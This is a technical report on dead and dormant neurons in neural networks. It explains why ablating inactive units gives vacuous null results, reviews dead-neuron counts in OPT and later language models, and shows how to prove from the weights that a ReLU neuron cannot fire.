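# Dead and dormant units in neural networks: when an ablation or edit cannot change the output

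## What an inactive unit is, and which edits it can block

A common way to find out what one part of a neural network does is to remove it and measure how the output changes. Researchers call this an ablation. If the output gets worse, they infer that the part was useful. If the output stays the same, the network may still need the part.

Suppose a neuron in a language model outputs zero on all ten thousand of a researcher's test sentences. If she forces its output to zero and reruns the model, every prediction will stay the same, because the edit replaces zero with zero. She might conclude that the neuron plays no role in the task. But she could have predicted the result from the neuron's original values without running the experiment, and the result would have been the same whatever the neuron does on other text.

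### Neurons, heads and latents

A neuron takes a list of numbers x from earlier in the network, multiplies each by the matching incoming weight in w, and adds up the products and one more number, the bias b. The total, z = w·x + b, is the neuron's pre-activation. A fixed function, the nonlinearity, turns z into the activation a. The neuron then multiplies a by each of its outgoing weights, u, and sends the results onward. Training sets w, b and u, which then stay the same from one input to the next, while z and a vary.

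The simplest nonlinearity to consider here is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which computes a = max(z, 0), so it outputs z when z is positive and zero otherwise. Maas, Hannun and Ng (2013), in *Rectifier Nonlinearities Improve Neural Network Acoustic Models*, compared it with the older tanh function in speech recognition networks. A tanh neuron that is "off" outputs a value near −1, whereas a ReLU neuron that is off outputs exactly 0. In the last hidden layer of their four-layer ReLU network, the average neuron was above zero on only 11% of inputs. It is therefore normal for such a neuron to be off on a given input, but a neuron that is off on every input deserves attention.

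Transformers, the networks behind current language models, keep a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the token's original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. A ReLU neuron adds its outgoing weights, scaled by its activation, to this sum, so it adds nothing when it is inactive. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) builds on this point.

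An attention head takes a weighted average of vectors computed from the current and earlier tokens, multiplies it by its own output matrix, and adds the result to the current token's residual stream. A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that turns a model's internal vector into a long list of numbers, called latents, only a few of which are non-zero. It then rebuilds the vector by adding up one fixed direction per latent, each scaled by that latent's value.

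"Unit" here means any single part of a network that a researcher can target, whether a neuron, head or latent. The evaluation distribution is the set of inputs, and token positions within them, on which the researcher measures an edit's effect. A unit is dead on a dataset if its activation is exactly zero on every input in the dataset. It is dormant if its activation or output is small, but not necessarily zero, according to a stated score and threshold.

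### What an ablation changes

Before an edit, a neuron sends a·u onward. If the edit replaces a with some other value a′, it sends a′·u. The difference is

(a′ − a)·u

and this is the only thing the edit does to the rest of the network. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, use the same factorisation for neurons and for other directions in a model's weights: a fixed vector times a coefficient that depends on the input, with the intervention overwriting the coefficient. For an attention head, whose output is a whole vector, the difference is the new vector minus the old one.

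Suppose that a′ = a at every position of every evaluation input. Then every later layer receives the same numbers as before and computes the same result, so the output doesn't change and the ablation is a no-op. This is true however large u is and however sensitive the later layers are to that direction.

The relevant a is the activation in the run that the researcher edits. If she removes forty units at once, removing units in earlier layers changes the inputs x to those in later layers, so a neuron that had zero activation in the untouched network may have a positive activation when she removes it.

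What a′ is depends on the kind of ablation, and Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, give formal definitions of the usual ones. Zero ablation replaces the unit's value with 0. Mean ablation replaces it with the unit's average over a distribution of inputs. Resample ablation replaces it with the value that the unit takes on another input x′, drawn independently from the same distribution. Substituting each into the formula gives the following, for a unit whose output is always 0 and for a unit whose output is always 3:

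| Ablation | Change in what the unit sends onward | Unit always at 0 | Unit always at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | (0 − a)·u | none | −3u |
| Mean | (average of a − a)·u | none | none |
| Resample | (a on x′ − a)·u | none | none |

Zero, mean and resample ablation have no effect on a dead unit. Mean and resample ablation also have no effect on a unit stuck at a constant non-zero value, but zero ablation of that unit may do a lot of damage.

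Large language models contain values very like the second kind. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found a few very large entries in the residual stream of LLaMA2-7B. These entries are single coordinates of the stream at particular tokens, not neurons, but the arithmetic of replacing them is the same. The largest averaged about 2,557 across 100 text sequences, with a standard deviation of 141, in a vector whose median magnitude was around 0.2. Setting four such entries to zero raised the model's perplexity on WikiText, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 5.47 to infinity, and cut its average accuracy on five benchmarks from 68.95% to 36.75%. Setting the same entries to their means left the perplexity at 5.47 and the accuracy at 68.94%. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025)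 found the same contrast in the newer LLaMA-3.2-3B, where zeroing raised perplexity from 7.26 to 18,440.82 and using the means left it at 7.26.

Someone who ran only the mean ablation would have reported no effect, even though the model stops working without these values. Whether that is a mistake depends on what they wanted to know. Li and Janson distinguish two ways an ablation can hurt. It can delete information about the input that later layers use, or it can insert misleading information, which they call spoofing and which includes putting the network into a state that never occurred in training. A constant carries no information about the input, so on their account the whole collapse after zeroing counts as spoofing. Their own method, optimal ablation, replaces a unit with whatever constant best preserves the original model's predictions. For a unit always at 3, that constant can simply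 be 3, so the measured importance is zero. Mean ablation therefore gives a fair answer about whether the unit provides later layers with information about the input, but a badly wrong one about whether it could be deleted.

No replacement value is harmless everywhere. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value for the model, and *The Hydra Effect* (2023) prefers resampling because it inserts only values that occur naturally. Yet in the image classifiers studied in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), ablating to zero did significantly less damage than ablating to the mean. The effect of a replacement value depends largely on where the unit's values usually lie. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) plotted the distributions of individual components of head outputs. Most were centred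 on zero, where zero and mean ablation are nearly the same, but a minority were centred elsewhere.

For dead units, the table shows "none" for every method, but this holds only when the averages and donor inputs come from the evaluation distribution. In practice they often come from elsewhere. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* computes the mean over deliberately corrupted versions of the task's inputs, and *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) uses a prompt from the general pre-training text as the donor. A neuron that is dead on the task's prompts may well fire on such a donor. Then a′ is positive, the "ablation" switches the neuron on, and any effect comes from a value the neuron never takes on the task.

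Ahmad and colleagues help explain why dead units are awkward targets for ablation. Using pairs of matched prompts, one true statement and one false, they place every ablation of a unit, including zero, mean and resample ablation, on a single axis. The axis is scaled by the difference between the unit's values on the two prompts, and the formula for an ablation's position divides by that difference. A dead unit has the same value on both prompts, so the difference is zero and the position is undefined.

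### One ReLU neuron under each edit

Researchers can edit a neuron in ways other than ablation. A ReLU neuron whose pre-activation stays between −3.1 and −0.8 across the whole test set has an activation of 0 on every test input.

Zeroing the unit does not change the output, and neither does replacing its activation with its mean or with its value on another test input. Multiplying its outgoing weights u by ten has no effect either, because 0 times 10u is still 0. Replacing u with random numbers would also leave the output unchanged.

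Fine-tuning, meaning further training on new data, uses the gradient of the error to set the direction and size of each weight's change. Let g be the gradient of the error with respect to the vector that the neuron's output feeds into. The gradient for the outgoing weights is a·g, which is zero because a is zero. The gradient for the incoming weights is (g·u)·s·x, where s is the slope of the ReLU at z. The slope is 1 for positive z and 0 for negative z, so this gradient is also zero, as is the gradient for the bias, (g·u)·s. Maas and colleagues noted in 2013 that gradient-based training will not adjust the weights of a unit that never activates. Fine-tuning on data like the test set therefore leaves this neuron's own weights unchanged.

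Fine-tuning may still reactivate the neuron indirectly. It changes the earlier layers that produce the inputs x, and z needs to rise by only a little over 0.8 on some input. The literature gives different impressions of how often this happens. *Maxwell's Demon at Work* (2024), a paper on removing inactive neurons to shrink networks, stresses how difficult recovery is once the incoming weights get no gradient. *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) works through a toy model in which ReLU neurons often go dead at individual training steps but rarely stay dead for the whole of training. The toy model has one tanh neuron, one ReLU neuron and no biases, so an input of the opposite sign is enough to turn the ReLU back on. Our neuron is much harder to reactivate because its z is at least 0.8 below zero on every test input, and the toy result is not a good reason to count on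 revival in a large network.

Weight decay is a separate exception because it shrinks weights a little toward zero at each training step, whatever the gradient, and so changes even a dead neuron's weights. Whether the neuron ever fires as a result depends on how decay treats the bias. If decay shrinks the incoming weights and the bias by the same factor, then for fixed inputs z shrinks by that factor too and stays negative. If decay doesn't apply to the bias, z drifts toward b, and a neuron with a positive bias will eventually fire. Other penalties that act directly on the weights can have a similar effect. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026) uses one that pushes the weight vectors in a layer toward unit length and toward right angles with one another. This penalty generally moves a dead neuron's incoming weights even when the task gives them no gradient,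 and it can revive some dead neurons but isn't guaranteed to.

Raising the bias b changes the network's output only if the increase is large enough to make some pre-activations positive. Raising b by 0.5 shifts the pre-activations to between −2.6 and −0.3, so they are all still negative and the output does not change. Raising it by 1.0 shifts them to between −2.1 and 0.2. The neuron now fires on inputs where z was originally above −1.0, adding at most 0.2u.

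Clamping a neuron forces its activation to a chosen value whatever the input, even if the neuron is otherwise inactive. Clamping this one to 5 adds 5u at every position where the researcher applies the clamp. If she had first multiplied the outgoing weights by ten, the clamp would add 50u. The earlier edit to u did change the network, but it didn't affect the output because the activation multiplying u was zero.

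| Edit | Pre-activation on the test set | Activation | Effect on what the neuron sends onward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | −3.1 to −0.8 | 0 | – |
| Zero ablation | −3.1 to −0.8 | 0 | none |
| Mean or resample ablation, with values from the test set | −3.1 to −0.8 | 0 | none |
| Outgoing weights × 10 | −3.1 to −0.8 | 0 | none |
| Fine-tuning on similar data, no weight decay | −3.1 to −0.8, unless earlier layers shift it | 0, with the same proviso | none, with the same proviso |
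| Bias + 0.5 | −2.6 to −0.3 | 0 | none |
| Bias + 1.0 | −2.1 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.2 | adds up to 0.2u, on some inputs |
| Clamp to 5 | −3.1 to −0.8, now without influence | 5 | adds 5u on every input |

Ablating this neuron, editing its outgoing weights or making a small change to its bias cannot change the output on this test set. The output can change if we clamp the neuron, change its bias by a large enough amount, or make an edit earlier in the network that pushes its pre-activation above zero.

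Whether editing a neuron can change the output depends on the test data as much as on the kind of edit. If the same neuron receives a new input on which its pre-activation is 2, zero ablation removes 2u, and multiplying the outgoing weights by ten adds 18u. Published definitions of a dead neuron therefore specify a dataset, though not the same one. *Maxwell's Demon at Work* requires zero output on the entire training set, *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* uses the current stream of data, and Voita and colleagues use a large and varied collection of text. Token position also matters. Voita and colleagues found neurons that activate only at the first few token positions, and all of them would appear dead in an experiment that edits and scores only the last token of long prompts.

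### Vacuous nulls and live ones

An intervention gives a null result when the measured output shows no detectable change. The result is a vacuous null if the intervention left the activation unchanged (a′ = a) at every input and position in the evaluation distribution, so the output could not have changed. For example, zeroing a neuron that is already zero throughout that distribution gives a vacuous null.

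A result that was certain in advance cannot favour one hypothesis over another. The ablation was certain to change nothing, whether the network relies on the neuron for some other kind of text or the neuron is useless everywhere. She already knew from the recorded activations that the neuron contributed nothing on her test sentences, and the ablation added nothing to that. The model's answers on those sentences may well still depend on the neuron staying off, which she could discover by clamping it on but not by ablating it.

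An edit can also change a live unit and leave the output the same. Owen and colleagues set the massive activations of OPT-6.7B, another Meta model, to zero. Their definition of such activations includes values above 100 and at least a thousand times the median, so this was a large change. Perplexity on WikiText was 10.99 both before and after. This null result is informative because the output could have changed, as it did in LLaMA-3.2-3B, which collapsed under the same edit. The researchers say they have not found a clear indicator of which models will collapse, so nobody could have known the OPT result beforehand.

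Even an informative null does not prove that a unit is unimportant, partly because of self-repair, in which later parts of the network make up for some of the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* gives the example of an attention head that directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, the score a model assigns before it computes probabilities. Ablating the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, so later components have made up about 0.3. If they had made up the full 0.5, the ablation would have shown no effect even though the head normally contributes to the output.

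Researchers disagree about why self-repair happens. Ahmad and colleagues argue that some later neurons already counteract the upstream signal in the intact model, in proportion to its strength. When an ablation weakens the signal, their counteracting effect weakens too, without anything switching on in response to the damage. In four language models judging statements true or false, 68 of the 81 later directions they tested responded roughly linearly to the upstream signal, and 52 of those 68 counteracted it. This is decent evidence for the mechanism on one task, with directions chosen because they promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, but it is less clear whether the mechanism explains self-repair in general. On any of these accounts, the ablated unit was live, and the researcher would have seen a change by measuring just downstream of it.

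Ablating an active part of a model can also leave its performance nearly unchanged if the model holds the same information elsewhere. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) examined experiments that train a probe, a simple classifier, to find a quantity in a model's activations, then delete the direction the probe found. When Jiang trained a fresh probe on the edited activations, it recovered the original accuracy in every case tested. The quantity was still present in other directions, so a near-zero drop in performance did not show that the model could do without it.

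The measurement can also be at fault. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) warns that right-or-wrong accuracy loses information when a model gets nearly everything right or nearly everything wrong, since scores can shift a good deal without flipping an answer. After a vacuous null, the scores are identical too. The same paper describes a coding error with the opposite result. A natural way to write "zero out head h" zeroes a block of numbers after the output matrix has mixed all the heads together, which removes a slice of every head's contribution. Ablating a dead head this way changes the output, even though the head contributed nothing to it.

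Units whose output is small but not zero fall between these two cases. Ablating one makes only a small change, so a null is unsurprising but not guaranteed. In every case, the relevant quantity is a′ − a, which a researcher can record in the same run as the ablation. If it is zero at every position she scores, the null is vacuous, no matter how many test sentences she used.

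## Neurons that never fire in the OPT language models

In 2023, Voita and colleagues counted the dead neurons in the feed-forward blocks of OPT, a family of language models from Meta, at sizes from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. Feed-forward blocks are the parts of a transformer layer that process each token position separately. OPT uses the ReLU there, so they could count exact zeros without choosing a threshold.

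A neuron can look dead because the sample lacks the kind of text that activates it, so the sample had to be broad. It contained over 20 million tokens, several times as many as the same researchers used for their other experiments. Much of it came from the Pile, a large public collection of text for training language models, and covered Wikipedia, mathematics problems, Hacker News, European Parliament proceedings, legal documents, PubMed abstracts and Stack Exchange. The rest was Reddit comments and computer code.

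In some layers of the 66B model, more than 70% of the neurons never fired. A feed-forward layer in that model has over 35,000 neurons, so that is roughly 25,000 silent neurons in a single layer.

All the dead neurons were in the first half of the network. Larger models had more dead neurons, and their live neurons fired less often. The layers with the most dead neurons also had the live neurons that fired least often.

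The exception is the 350M model, which has no dead neurons even though it uses the same ReLU. Voita and colleagues point out that it applies LayerNorm, which rescales the vector passing through the network, after each attention and feed-forward block, whereas the other OPT models apply it before. That is a plausible reason, but it rests on one model, and they don't explain how the change would prevent dead neurons.

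Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, made a partial check on OPT-6.7B. They used different text (yes-or-no questions, online comments, film reviews and two commonsense benchmarks) and examined only the first, middle and last layers. The share of neurons that never fired was 23.35% in the first layer, 0.24% in the middle one and 0.14% in the last. Storing the weights at lower precision, the subject of their paper, hardly changed the first-layer share, which was 23.45% at 8 bits and 23.43% at 4 bits. So the concentration in early layers doesn't depend on one particular collection of text.

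### Spare neurons or rare patterns

Voita and colleagues suggest that large models leave many early neurons unused because early layers have few concepts to represent relative to their number of neurons. These layers deal mostly with a limited number of shallow, discrete features, such as individual words, so a large model can dedicate neurons to many of them and still have some left over. Later layers deal with finer distinctions of meaning, which far outnumber the neurons, so few neurons can specialise and none are left unused.

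Their best evidence comes from the live neurons in the same layers, many of which are token detectors. A neuron counts as a token detector if it responds to at most a handful of tokens, if it fires at least 95% of the time when one of them appears, and if those tokens account for at least 95% of its firings. The 66B model has 5,351 such neurons. One in layer 5 responds to the word "weather" with or without a capital letter or a preceding space. No single layer has detectors for more than about 1,500 tokens, but the layers mostly cover different tokens, and together they cover over 10,000.

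In more than 80% of these detectors, the outgoing weights point away from the token that triggers them. When the "weather" neuron fires, it pushes the residual stream away from "weather" and toward likely next words such as "patterns" and "conditions". A neuron that rarely fires can therefore have a specific function on the few tokens that activate it.

This makes the dead neurons harder to interpret, because a detector for a sufficiently rare word would be silent on all 20 million tokens. Voita and colleagues acknowledge that their dead neurons may be unable to fire on any input, or may respond to patterns too rare to have appeared in the sample. They add that the second possibility would further support their account, because it would mean that the model assigns neurons to very specific things. That may be right, but it also means the dead neurons are weak evidence for the account, which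 fits equally well whether they have no function or detect rare strings.

### What silence on 20 million tokens proves

Suppose that a neuron fires on each token independently with probability p. The chance that it stays at zero for n tokens is (1 − p)ⁿ. To get a 95% upper bound on p, set this equal to 0.05 and solve:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

With n at 20 million, the bound is 1.5 firings per 10 million tokens. A neuron that fires more often than this would have had at least a 95% chance of firing at least once in the sample.

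OPT's training text ran to about 180 billion tokens, so a neuron that fires on 1.5 in 10 million tokens would have fired about 27,000 times during training. It would have received a gradient each time, giving it many chances to learn a specific response. The sample shows that these neurons are rarely on, but it is far too small to show that they have no function.

The 95% confidence also applies to only one neuron at a time. If 25,000 neurons all fired at exactly the bounding rate, about 1,250 of them would look dead. To be 95% confident about all 25,000 at once, a researcher has to allow each neuron only a 0.05/25,000 chance of staying silent by luck. This raises the bound from 3/n to about 13/n, or 6.6 in 10 million.

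A bigger problem is that tokens within a document are not independent. A neuron that responds to the vocabulary of contract law may fire fifty times in one court opinion and never in a thousand recipes, so twenty million tokens provide much less information about it than twenty million independent draws would. It is safer to calculate the bound from the number of documents. If the tokens came from 20,000 documents of about 1,000 tokens each (a figure chosen for illustration), the bound is 3/20,000, meaning the neuron could fire in up to 1.5 of every 10,000 documents.

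How much this matters depends on how the firings cluster. If the neuron fires only once in each document that triggers it, 1.5 in 10,000 documents is 1.5 in 10 million tokens, the same as before. If it fires on 100 of the 1,000 tokens in each of those documents, its overall rate could be 1.5 in 100,000 tokens, a hundred times higher, and the sample could still have missed it.

| The neuron stayed at zero on | 95% upper bound on how often it fires |
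|---|---|
| 20 million independent tokens | 1.5 in 10 million tokens |
| 20,000 documents | 1.5 in 10,000 documents |
| 1,000 documents from one source, such as legal texts | 3 in 1,000 documents of that source |
| 200 test prompts | 1.5 in 100 similar prompts |

These bounds assume that the documents were drawn at random, and they don't cover kinds of text that the sample leaves out. If legal texts supply 1,000 of the 20,000 documents, the bound for legal texts is twenty times looser than the bound for the mixture.

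If a researcher ablates one of these silent neurons and evaluates the model on 200 new documents from the same mixture, the neuron has at most about a 3% chance of firing anywhere in them, so a null result is very probably vacuous. But if she ablates all 25,000 silent neurons in the layer, and each has close to that 3% chance, about 750 of them will fire somewhere in the 200 documents, and the ablation is no longer guaranteed to leave the output unchanged.

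Her evaluation set will probably differ from a random sample of Wikipedia, Reddit and the other sources. For example, it may be 200 prompts on a single subject, written to one template. If the subject is rare minerals, a neuron that responds to mineral names could fire in every one of her prompts while firing in only one document in 10,000 overall, which is within the bound. Anyone who assumed that ablating a neuron on the published list of dead neurons cannot change the output would be wrong about this neuron on all 200 prompts.

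The opposite inference, from a small set to text in general, is even weaker. If a neuron is silent on her 200 prompts, it might still fire on as many as one in 67 prompts of the same kind. Rare autoencoder features also often look dead within a single batch, so *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) counts them over windows of ten to fifty million tokens.

A researcher can check whether a neuron fires on her evaluation set, without statistical estimates, by running the unedited model on the whole set and recording the neuron's activation at every position where she plans to edit it. This needs little hardware even for a large model. Voita and colleagues recorded the activations of the 66B model on a single GPU by loading one layer at a time.

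### Neurons that fire only at certain positions

While counting dead neurons, Voita and colleagues found some that fire only at the first few token positions. OPT's inputs begin with a special marker for the start of a text. They found that many neurons fire mostly on this marker, and they left it out when they looked for token detectors. A researcher who runs the model without the marker, or discards the first position, will see these neurons fire much less, and some may not fire at all.

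The observation led them to search for positional neurons more generally. They ran texts of the full 2,048 tokens through each model and measured how much a token's position reveals about whether a neuron is on. Let f be the share of all tokens on which the neuron fires, and f_p its share at position p. The measure is the mutual information between firing and position, averaged over T positions:

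I = (1/T) Σ [ f_p log(f_p/f) + (1 − f_p) log((1 − f_p)/(1 − f)) ]

If the neuron fires equally often at every position, f_p always equals f and I is zero. The paper calls a neuron positional if I is above 0.05.

Some neurons in the OPT models switch on and off in regular bands along the text. Ten of these neurons, in the second layer of the 125M model, together cover every position, and all ten are needed to do so. Other neurons fire only before a certain position, or only after it. The larger models have no banded neurons and rely on looser positional patterns.

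If a neuron always fires at the first five positions and never afterwards, it scores only about 0.02, which is below the 0.05 cut-off. The score is low because the neuron is off almost everywhere, leaving little variation for position to explain. The count of positional neurons therefore misses some of the neurons that prompted the search, which makes it unsuitable as a list of neurons that only look dead on later tokens.

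The effect of an ablation can depend on token position. A neuron that fires only after position 1,000 is dead on every benchmark of short prompts, no matter how many prompts it contains. If a neuron fires only at the first few positions, zeroing it at the last token of a long prompt changes nothing, but zeroing it at every position can change the output. Attention carries information from early tokens to later ones, so an edit at position 2 can change the prediction at position 500. If someone records activations only at the last token and then ablates at all positions, recorded zeros don't guarantee that the output will stay the same.

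The tendency also appears outside OPT. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) trained new models with ReLUs and examined the activations of one 1.5-billion-parameter model on about a million tokens. Far more of its neurons fired at the first tokens of a sequence than at later ones, and the number dropped exponentially.

### How ReLU neurons die

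The dead neurons may not all be detectors for rare patterns, because training can also produce neurons that no longer respond to anything. The usual cause is a single weight update that is too big. Researchers studied this "dying ReLU" problem for years before anyone looked for it in large language models.

Suppose a neuron has two inputs, each between 0 and 1, with weights of 1 and a bias of 0. Its pre-activation lies between 0 and 2, so it fires on nearly everything. Training then reaches an example where both inputs are 1 and the neuron's output made the error worse. The update subtracts the same amount, the learning rate times the gradient, from each weight and from the bias. If that amount is 0.1, the weights become 0.9 and the bias −0.1, so the pre-activation ranges from −0.1 to 1.7 and the neuron still works. If the amount is 1.2, the weights become −0.2 and the bias −1.2, so the pre-activation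 ranges from −1.6 to −1.2 and the neuron is off for every possible input.

The neuron will also tend to stay off, because its own weights no longer receive any gradient. *Deep Learning Activation Functions* (2024), a survey, lists high learning rates and large negative biases as aggravating factors, and in the example the high learning rate produces the large negative bias. *Maxwell's Demon at Work* uses "dead" only for neurons that go silent during training and stay silent, and calls a neuron "inactive" if it is merely silent on the training set at a given moment.

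A dead neuron blocks the gradient that would have passed through it, but the neurons that feed into it still get gradient through its live neighbours. They lose all gradient only if every neuron in a layer is inactive and the network has no route around that layer. Some accounts overstate the effect, such as *How Does Fourier Analysis Network Work?* (2025), which describes a dead neuron as preventing the neurons that feed into it from learning.

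A whole layer can be silent before any training. *Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions at Initialization* (2023) describes this as a common problem with the standard ways of choosing random initial weights. The risk grows with depth. If the initial weights are symmetric around zero and the biases are zero, each pre-activation for a single input is equally likely to be positive or negative, so a layer of k neurons is silent on that input with probability 1/2ᵏ. With four neurons per layer that is 1 in 16, and a network of fifty such layers has a 96% chance of containing at least one silent layer. With a thousand neurons per layer the chance is practically zero.

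*The effect of Target Normalization and Momentum on Dying ReLU* (2020) credits Lu and colleagues with showing that symmetric initialisation leads to a dead network as depth goes to infinity, and that asymmetric initialisation can prevent this. *Probabilistic bounds on neuron death in deep rectifier networks* (2020) gives upper and lower bounds on the probability of a dead network and another initialisation scheme to avoid one. But Douglas and Yu (2018), in *Why ReLU Units Sometimes Die*, analysed a simplified model of a single ReLU unit and concluded that dying units can slow learning regardless of how the weights are initialised.

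Silent layers at initialisation don't explain the dead neurons in OPT, since OPT-66B has tens of thousands of neurons per layer and many of them fire. Oversized updates might explain them, but the location of the dead neurons differs from what Douglas and Yu found when they also trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures. In those classifiers, the probability that a unit was on tended to fall from the input layer toward the output, whereas OPT's dead neurons are at the input end. Their result held for layers without skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged, and every transformer layer has such connections as part of the residual stream. The older work therefore shows how a ReLU neuron can die, but it doesn't predict where in a transformer the dead neurons will be.

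Voita and colleagues studied the finished models and did not trace the dead neurons back through training. The 70% they counted as dead may include neurons that one bad update killed early on, neurons that gradually stopped firing near the end, and neurons that still fire on some rare string. No sample of text can show that a neuron will never fire on any input, but for some neurons this can be proved from the weights alone.

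### Models since OPT

The OPT figures are from 2023 and cover models released in 2022. Most language models now use a different nonlinearity. Llama, Qwen and Mistral use SiLU, a smooth function that is almost never exactly zero, so there would be almost no exact zeros to count in them.

The main exception is Nvidia's Nemotron family. *Training nGPT* (2026) notes that the Nemotron-3 architecture uses squared ReLU, max(z, 0)². Its value and slope are both zero wherever ordinary ReLU is zero, so the same edits have no effect when a neuron is off. According to *BitSparse* (2026), a paper on saving memory during training, Nemotron-H-8B and the small research model Modded-NanoGPT also use squared ReLU.

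A count of dead neurons like the one for OPT is hard to find for any widely used model of 2025 or 2026. Researchers more often report sparsity, the share of activations that are zero. In Nemotron-H-8B it averages 92.73%, and across 256 batches of text the lowest value was 91.76%. Sparsity doesn't show how many neurons are dead, because it would be about 93% whether every neuron fired on about 7% of tokens or 93% of neurons were dead and the rest always fired. The 162-million-parameter Modded-NanoGPT starts training at about 50% zeros, as expected from symmetric random weights, and soon reaches 82%. This shows that activity falls during training, but not how the remaining activity is spread over the neurons.

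High sparsity makes it more likely that a working neuron never fires on a small evaluation set. In the 1.5-billion-parameter models that Cetin and colleagues trained, each feed-forward layer has 5,632 neurons. Without a sparsity penalty in training, an average of 911 fired on each token. A mild penalty on activations reduced that average to below 30, or about 0.5%, with no visible loss of performance. Suppose a researcher scores only the last token of each of 100 unrelated prompts. A neuron that fires on 0.5% of tokens has a 60% chance of being off at all 100 positions. Ablating neurons with that firing rate at those positions would therefore have no effect for over half of them, even though they fire on other tokens. Some neurons in these models are probably dead, since Cetin and colleagues report preliminary evidence that measures against dead neurons improve the sparsest models.

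*Aurora* (Dewulf, Pai and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed recent study of neuron death, uses a looser definition. It examines models trained with Muon, an optimizer (a rule for turning gradients into weight updates) that has become popular for large language models. Muon evens out the update to a layer's weight matrix as a whole, but the rows, which each hold one neuron's incoming weights, can still get very unequal updates. A neuron with small gradients gets small updates and continues to contribute little, so its gradients stay small.

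The researchers tested two public models trained with Muon. They classed a neuron as dead if its share of the update was below 1% of the layer's average and its typical activation was below 5% of the layer's median. By this report's definitions, such a neuron is dormant, because its activation need not be zero. In Rnj-1, which has 8.3 billion parameters, about 5,630 of 524,288 neurons met the test, and beyond layer ten they made up less than 0.1% of each layer. In Laguna-XS.2, 28.6% of the neurons in the first layer met it. OPT predates Muon, so this mechanism can't explain its dead neurons, but they are also concentrated in the early layers.

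When they trained their own models with an optimizer that evens out the rows, the dormant neurons disappeared and the models predicted text better. This suggests that the neurons were not spare, because activating surplus neurons in the early layers should not have helped much. However, the new optimizer changed the updates to all the neurons, so the improvement may not have come from the revived ones.

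The same neurons were also dormant on web text, code and mathematics, with an overlap above 99%. Dewulf and colleagues take this as a sign that the neurons contribute little to anything, rather than being specialised for a kind of text missing from some of the datasets. The overlap is good evidence that the neurons don't serve only one kind of text, such as code, but much weaker evidence that they don't detect something rare. The paper measures root-mean-square activation, which for a neuron that fires on one token in a million is a thousandth of its firing value. Such a neuron would have to fire at more than fifty times the layer's median to rise above the 5% threshold.

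## Proving that a ReLU neuron cannot fire

For some neurons, we can prove from the weights alone, without sampling inputs, that the pre-activation never rises above zero on a stated set of allowed inputs, called a domain. Such a neuron is provably dead on that domain.

A proof that a ReLU neuron cannot fire must specify which inputs are allowed, because any neuron with a non-zero incoming weight will fire on some input if its inputs can take any value. In MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits, pixel brightness is between 0 and 1, so a neuron that fires only when a pixel reaches 50 will never fire on these images.

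Much of the work on finding such neurons aims to make networks smaller. In *Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks*, Serra, Kumar and Ramalingam (2020) set out to remove neurons without changing the network's output on any allowed input. They call a neuron "stably inactive" if it outputs zero for every allowed input.

### Bounding the pre-activation

Suppose a neuron has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, with weights 0.5 and −1 and a bias of −0.7. Its pre-activation is z = 0.5x₁ − x₂ − 0.7. This is largest when x₁ is 1, because its weight is positive, and x₂ is 0, because its weight is negative. The maximum is therefore 0.5 + 0 − 0.7 = −0.2. Since z is always negative, the ReLU outputs 0 for every allowed input, so the neuron is provably dead.

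This method, called interval arithmetic, extends to later layers by passing ranges forward instead of single values. If a pre-activation lies between −1 and 2, the activation lies between 0 and 2, and the next layer uses that range as its input.

The interval maximum is exact in the first layer if the inputs can vary independently. In later layers it can be too high, because activations that depend on the same input can't always reach their maximums together. For example, an input x between 0 and 1 might feed two neurons, h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(1 − x), which each range from 0 to 1. If a neuron in the next layer has pre-activation h₁ + h₂ − 1.5, its interval maximum is 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5, which isn't enough to prove that it can't fire. But h₁ + h₂ = x + (1 − x) = 1 for every x in this range, so the true pre-activation is always −0.5 and the neuron is dead.

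Interval arithmetic can overestimate a neuron's maximum pre-activation but never underestimate it, so the neuron is provably dead if the computed maximum is zero or below. If the computed maximum is above zero, the neuron may or may not be able to fire.

### Finding the true maximum

Mixed-integer linear programming avoids this error by keeping track of the shared input. The researcher writes the whole network up to the neuron as a set of constraints on the same x, and a solver searches for the x that makes the pre-activation largest. A ReLU is not linear, so each one needs an on/off switch s. Serra and colleagues split the pre-activation y into the activation h and a second number k:

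y = h − k

0 ≤ h ≤ M·s

0 ≤ k ≤ K·(1 − s)

s = 0 or 1

M and K are constant upper bounds on h and k. If s is 1, k must be 0, so h equals y, which is possible only if y is not negative. If s is 0, h must be 0, which is possible only if y is not positive. The constraints therefore reproduce the ReLU exactly.

In the example above, both first-layer neurons' switches can be 1 for every allowed x. The solver then uses h₁ = x and h₂ = 1 − x and finds the true maximum of −0.5.

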